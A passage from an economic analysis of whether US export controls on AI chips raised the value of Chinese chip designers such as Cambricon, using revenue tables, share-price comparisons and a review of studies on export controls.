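**Chinese policy.** In December 2025, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported, citing the Financial Times, that Beijing had begun to distribute a list of approved AI hardware suppliers to public bodies. The list included only Cambricon and Huawei, and extended an older list of approved Chinese technology that guides tens of billions of yuan in public purchases a year. This is good evidence that policy helped Cambricon. It can't explain why investors paid so much for Moore Threads and MetaX, which were not on the list,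 though investors may have expected Beijing to add them.

About 29% of the increase in the value of Hurun's 50 places came from shares in Moore Threads and MetaX rising above their offer prices. MiniMax's similarly high price-to-sales ratio suggests that investors paid high prices for new listings whether or not US export restrictions protected them.

The restrictions may have contributed to the listings, however. Xie (2025), in *Survival, not scale*, an analysis from the consultancy Sinolytics, argues that Chinese AI chip companies had to go public because private capital was becoming scarce while US controls limited their access to tools and foundries. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) also cites the cost of research. Moore Threads and MetaX both began formal preparations to list between November 2024 and January 2025, before Washington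 restricted the H20. The 2025 restrictions therefore did not prompt the listings, though earlier ones may have.

### Comparing companies on Hurun's own lists

Economists often estimate a policy's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that the policy affects and subtract the change in a similar group that it does not affect. The second change is an estimate of how the first group would have changed without the policy, so the method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

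Hurun's lists allow a crude comparison. Cambricon's value rose 165% between the two lists, while that of iFlytek, a speech recognition company, rose 12%, a difference of 153 percentage points. The value of SenseTime, a computer vision company, rose at least 46%, so its difference from Cambricon is at most 119 points. Both comparisons suggest that something raised Cambricon's value well beyond the general rise in Chinese AI shares.

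Comparing Cambricon with Horizon Robotics gives a very different result. Horizon sells chips and software for cars, while the US rules target data-centre chips. Horizon was on the January 2025 list but outside the top three, so it was worth no more than 50 billion yuan. A year later it was worth 120 billion, a rise of at least 140%. That leaves at most 25 percentage points of Cambricon's rise to attribute to the restrictions.

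None of these companies is an ideal comparison. The restrictions may have held back iFlytek and SenseTime, which need computing power, and this would exaggerate the difference. Horizon had its own reasons to grow, such as demand for assisted driving. The spread from 25 to 153 points mostly shows how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison.

### Cambricon's sales by quarter

Sales are a better test of diverted demand than share prices, which reflect investors' hopes rather than customers' purchases. The quarterly revenue figures for Cambricon in the table are calculated from its half-year and nine-month totals and the quarterly changes that Cheng and others report.

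| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Chinese buyers' access to Nvidia chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 1.1 | H20 available without a licence |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8 | US requires a licence for the H20 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7 | US promises licences, Chinese officials discourage buyers |
| Q4 2025 | 1.9 | China reportedly bars foreign chips from new state-funded data centres |
| Q1 2026 | 2.9 | US allows H200 licences, Chinese customs stops the chips |
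| Q2 2026 | 3.1 | H200 still mostly blocked |
| Q3 2026 | 3.5 | First H200 deliveries |

Cambricon's sales surge began before Washington restricted the H20. In the first quarter of 2025, when Chinese companies could still buy the chip freely, Cambricon sold nearly as much as in all of 2024. According to Cheng, the third quarter of 2025 was its fourth profitable quarter in a row, so it first became profitable in late 2024. Its revenue rose about 60% in the quarter when Washington imposed the restriction, which fits well with demand shifting from the H20 to Cambricon.

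The third quarter of 2025 is harder to explain by demand alone. Nvidia's H20 sales had almost stopped, but Cambricon did not immediately gain sales. Its revenue fell 2.4% from the previous quarter and its profit fell 17%. A shortage of capacity at SMIC is a plausible explanation. Customers may also have been using up Nvidia chips they had bought before April.

According to TrendForce, Cambricon attributes its growth in the first half of 2026 to expanding its market and to more customers adopting AI. This is standard language for a company report and is consistent with any cause of higher demand.

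### Studies of export controls

Research on export controls has mostly measured patents and the costs to American companies. In January 2026, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there was still little evidence on how controls affect the finances of the foreign companies they target.

After the US put Chinese companies on the Entity List, they produced fewer and less valuable patents than comparable unlisted companies, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The declines were smaller for companies that already had many patents and for those in sectors technologically closer to the US. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren are all on the Entity List, so this is some evidence that the restrictions have made their research harder.

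A company that invents less may still gain market value, because it can sell more if its strongest competitor leaves the market. The patent studies also cover listed companies in many industries, and most of those companies did not gain a protected market when they lost their American suppliers.

The four data-centre chip designers in Hurun's ranking allow a very small comparison between listed and unlisted companies. MetaX is the only one that BIS did not add to the Entity List in 2022 or 2023. Its revenue grew 127% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 107% at Cambricon and 319% at Moore Threads. These figures don't suggest that MetaX did better because it was unlisted, but the listing may make little practical difference, since TSMC cannot freely make powerful data-centre chips for MetaX either.

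*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) examines patent applications between the two countries in fields affected by US tariffs. After the tariffs, American applications in China fell 40% relative to those from other countries, and the drop persisted for the next 20 months. Chinese applications in the United States fell 30%, and then a further 10%. The design is fairly strong because it compares affected fields with other fields and the US with other countries. But the study covers tariffs, which raise the price of imports, rather than export restrictions, which cut off supply. The results show that trade conflict can quickly reduce the exchange of technology, but not whether Chinese chip designers gain or lose from it.

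Crosignani, Silva and colleagues compared US suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar firms. The affected suppliers lost revenue and profit, cut jobs and received less bank lending, but their capital spending did not change significantly. The Chinese customers partly replaced the suppliers they lost. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, independent studies found that China increased its own innovation and bought more from non-American companies.

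That is probably the closest evidence for Hurun's claim, since it shows what customers do when they lose an American supplier. Cambricon benefits when its customers look to replace Nvidia, but it is also a target of the controls and has to replace TSMC. The average effect on Chinese companies under export controls is therefore weak evidence of the effect on Cambricon.

### How an event study works

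An event study measures how a share price reacts to news. Suppose that Washington announces a rule and Cambricon's shares rise 6% the next day. If the whole market rose 2%, the simplest method counts the other 4% as the "abnormal return", the part that the market does not explain. A more careful version allows for the fact that some shares usually move more than the market:

Abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

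The researcher estimates *a* and *b* from the months before the event. If *b* is 1.5, a 2% rise in the market would normally lift the share price by about 3%. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return, which allows for investors who react late.

*The Price of Permission* (2026) uses both versions. For Malaysia, it follows shares that the securities regulator adds to an official list of compliant companies. It subtracts the average Malaysian return from each share's return every day and adds up the differences over the period from the first trading day after the announcement to the tenth day after that. It then compares each share with three that were already on the list and had similar size, past returns, volatility and trading volume, because large, heavily traded shares may react differently from small ones.

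This method is hard to apply to Cambricon because its closest matches are other Chinese chip designers, which the same rules affect. Subtracting their returns would remove much of the effect the study is meant to find. The dates are also uncertain because news of a rule often leaks, and investors react, before the announcement.

Cambricon's share price is also extremely volatile. If its abnormal return typically varied by 4 percentage points a day, an illustrative figure, the typical variation over three days would be 4 × √3, or about 7 points. An export rule would then have to move the shares by about 14 points for the effect to stand out clearly from chance. Averaging four events would lower that threshold to about 7 points, but detecting an average effect of 2 points would take almost 50 events.

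### A timing test for Cambricon

The next table compares Cambricon's market capitalisation before and after changes in Nvidia's access to China. The intervals are much longer than in an event study, and the figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Market capitalisation is safer to compare than share price because Cambricon issued bonus shares, which lower the price of each share without changing the company's value.

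| Change in Nvidia's access | Before (billion yuan) | After (billion yuan) | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly narrower, April to November 2025 | 238 (18 December 2024) | 560 (2 December 2025) | +135% |
| Wider: US decision on the H200, 8 December 2025 | 560 (2 December 2025) | 630 (9 January 2026) | +13% |
| Slightly wider: first H200 deliveries, by August 2026 | about 1,000 (30 June 2026) | 574 (27 October 2026) | −43% |
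| Narrower: US rule on remote access, 19 November 2026 | about 569 (17 November 2026) | about 592 (26 November 2026) | +4% |

If diverted demand drove the share price, Cambricon should gain when access narrows and lose when it widens. That happened in three of the four cases. If each case were a coin toss, at least three would match 31% of the time, and all four would match about 6% of the time. The test therefore cannot establish much, and each match has another plausible explanation.

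The 135% rise took almost a year, during which Cambricon's revenue multiplied and investors bid up Chinese AI shares generally. When Cambricon's value reached 1 trillion yuan around the end of June 2026, Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026) put the record in the context of worldwide AI investment, citing a South Korean plan for the government, Samsung and SK to spend a combined 6.2 quadrillion won or so ($4 trillion). The later fall came amid doubts about such spending, which are a much stronger explanation for it than the small number of H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent.

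The one clear loosening of restrictions, in December 2025, goes against the prediction. Cambricon gained 13% over the five weeks around the decision. Moore Threads' value rose more, from 282 billion yuan at the close on 5 December to more than 380 billion a week later, although President Trump had announced in between that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip. MetaX's shares rose as much as 755% on their first day of trading, about a week after the announcement (DW, 2025).

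Beijing did keep the H200 out, as investors may have expected. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had received no revenue from H200 sales to China. US conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use their Nvidia purchases abroad. People wanted the chips enough to smuggle them, so weak demand does not explain the lack of sales. By 2026, Beijing's limits were protecting Chinese chip designers from the H200 at least as much as Washington's were.

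The rule on remote access offers the shortest interval, but even there it is hard to isolate one cause. On the morning of 18 November, Cambricon's shares rose 5.55% in half an hour, just after Nvidia had told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. The shares lost a little of that gain over the next week. On 27 November, more than a week after the rule took effect, they rose 16%. Including that day would raise the total gain from 4% to 21%.

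The new rule may also have contributed to the rally in chip suppliers' shares around 1 December. According to the Orient Securities report that Yicai cites, limited access to advanced chipmaking is increasing demand for packaging, testing and lithography equipment. Suppliers of that equipment can gain from a production restriction even if chip designers that use foundries lose.

### Did the restrictions build up Nvidia's rivals?

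Jensen Huang argues that the restrictions gave Chinese companies the market they needed to catch up. Liu reports in *China's 10 Most Important Chip Design Firms* that Huang has repeatedly warned lawmakers about Huawei's rise. Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, makes a similar argument without Huang's commercial interest. DW reports that in December 2025 she said the controls had created a protected market for high-end chips in China. She added that policy support and better access to capital had also improved the companies' prospects.

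Supporters of the restrictions reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes slowing that effort as one of the controls' aims. All seven chip firms in Hurun's top ten predate the 2022 rules, and Cambricon's founders proposed their AI chip in 2010. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for older kinds of chip grew four times as fast as global demand from 2014 to 2025 and now makes up about half the world's total. CSIS attributes Chinese companies' switch to domestic suppliers to fear of future restrictions, government pressure and better products.

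This reply is right about Beijing's intentions but explains less about customers' choices. Cambricon relied on government and state-owned customers until orders from large internet companies took off in 2024. Government policy kept the company going, but apparently did not lead private buyers to choose its chips while they could get enough from Nvidia. The restrictions and Cambricon's better chips probably did more to win those buyers over.

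Recent decisions by Chinese buyers support Huang's argument more directly. Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips as the new rule makes computing power abroad less dependable. MiniMax has designed its M4 model with Huawei's and T-Head's chips in mind. The chip firms leading Hurun's ranking may get only a modest part of this business, since Huawei and T-Head sell more chips than any of them.

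Huxiu also reports that Huang told Congress there was "basically no difference" between a Chinese company remotely using chips in Singapore and owning them. If he is right, the restrictions diverted less demand before November 2026 than the import figures suggest, because Chinese developers could rent the chips they could not buy.

Another argument against the restrictions is that losing Chinese customers would reduce American chipmakers' revenue and then their spending on research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, uses an economic model to make this case. The mechanism is reasonable, and the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found among US suppliers partly support it. But a study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation. Hurun also found that 26 American chip companies increased their revenue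 in China by an average of 20% in 2025, according to Qi in *US chipmakers in China see revenue rise, defying trade tensions*. Many of those companies mainly sell chips that the AI rules do not cover, so the average is not a good measure of what Nvidia lost.

Selling freely to China would not necessarily have held its industry back either. The Congressional Research Service notes that looser US policy before 2018 gave American companies revenue but also let China develop some competitive capabilities. Chinese engineers can learn from the chips and tools they buy, as well as from working without them.

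Many supporters of the restrictions think the limits on production matter more than lost sales. They point out that Chinese companies still can't build the equipment needed for the most advanced chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the industry by 2028. The analyst Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that this goal was not credible for the advanced chips used in AI, though it might be possible for simpler components. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, which fits his view.

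Critics answer that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings analysis of DeepSeek, which suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing developers to do more with limited computing power. That could well be true of software, but it is less convincing for chip production, where even the designer of an excellent chip must share SMIC's capacity and a small supply of Chinese memory.

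Much of this dispute arises because supporters of the restrictions mostly care about how much computing power China has, while Hurun ranks companies by value. Restrictions can reduce the chip supply and still make the remaining Chinese suppliers more valuable, because customers compete for the chips those suppliers can deliver. Evidence that China is short of computing power therefore does not refute Hoogewerf's claim.

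The harder question for his claim is whether Cambricon would be worth more if it could use TSMC and foreign memory but Nvidia could compete freely. Its history suggests it would be worth less. Before the US added it to the Entity List in December 2022, Cambricon faced fewer obstacles to foreign manufacturing but had to compete with Nvidia's best products, and it was a small company with regular losses. This is only moderate evidence, because its chips and the demand for AI have changed enormously since then. For a stronger designer such as Huawei, which could sell far more chips than it can make, losing access to TSMC may well have cost more than the company gained from the protected market.
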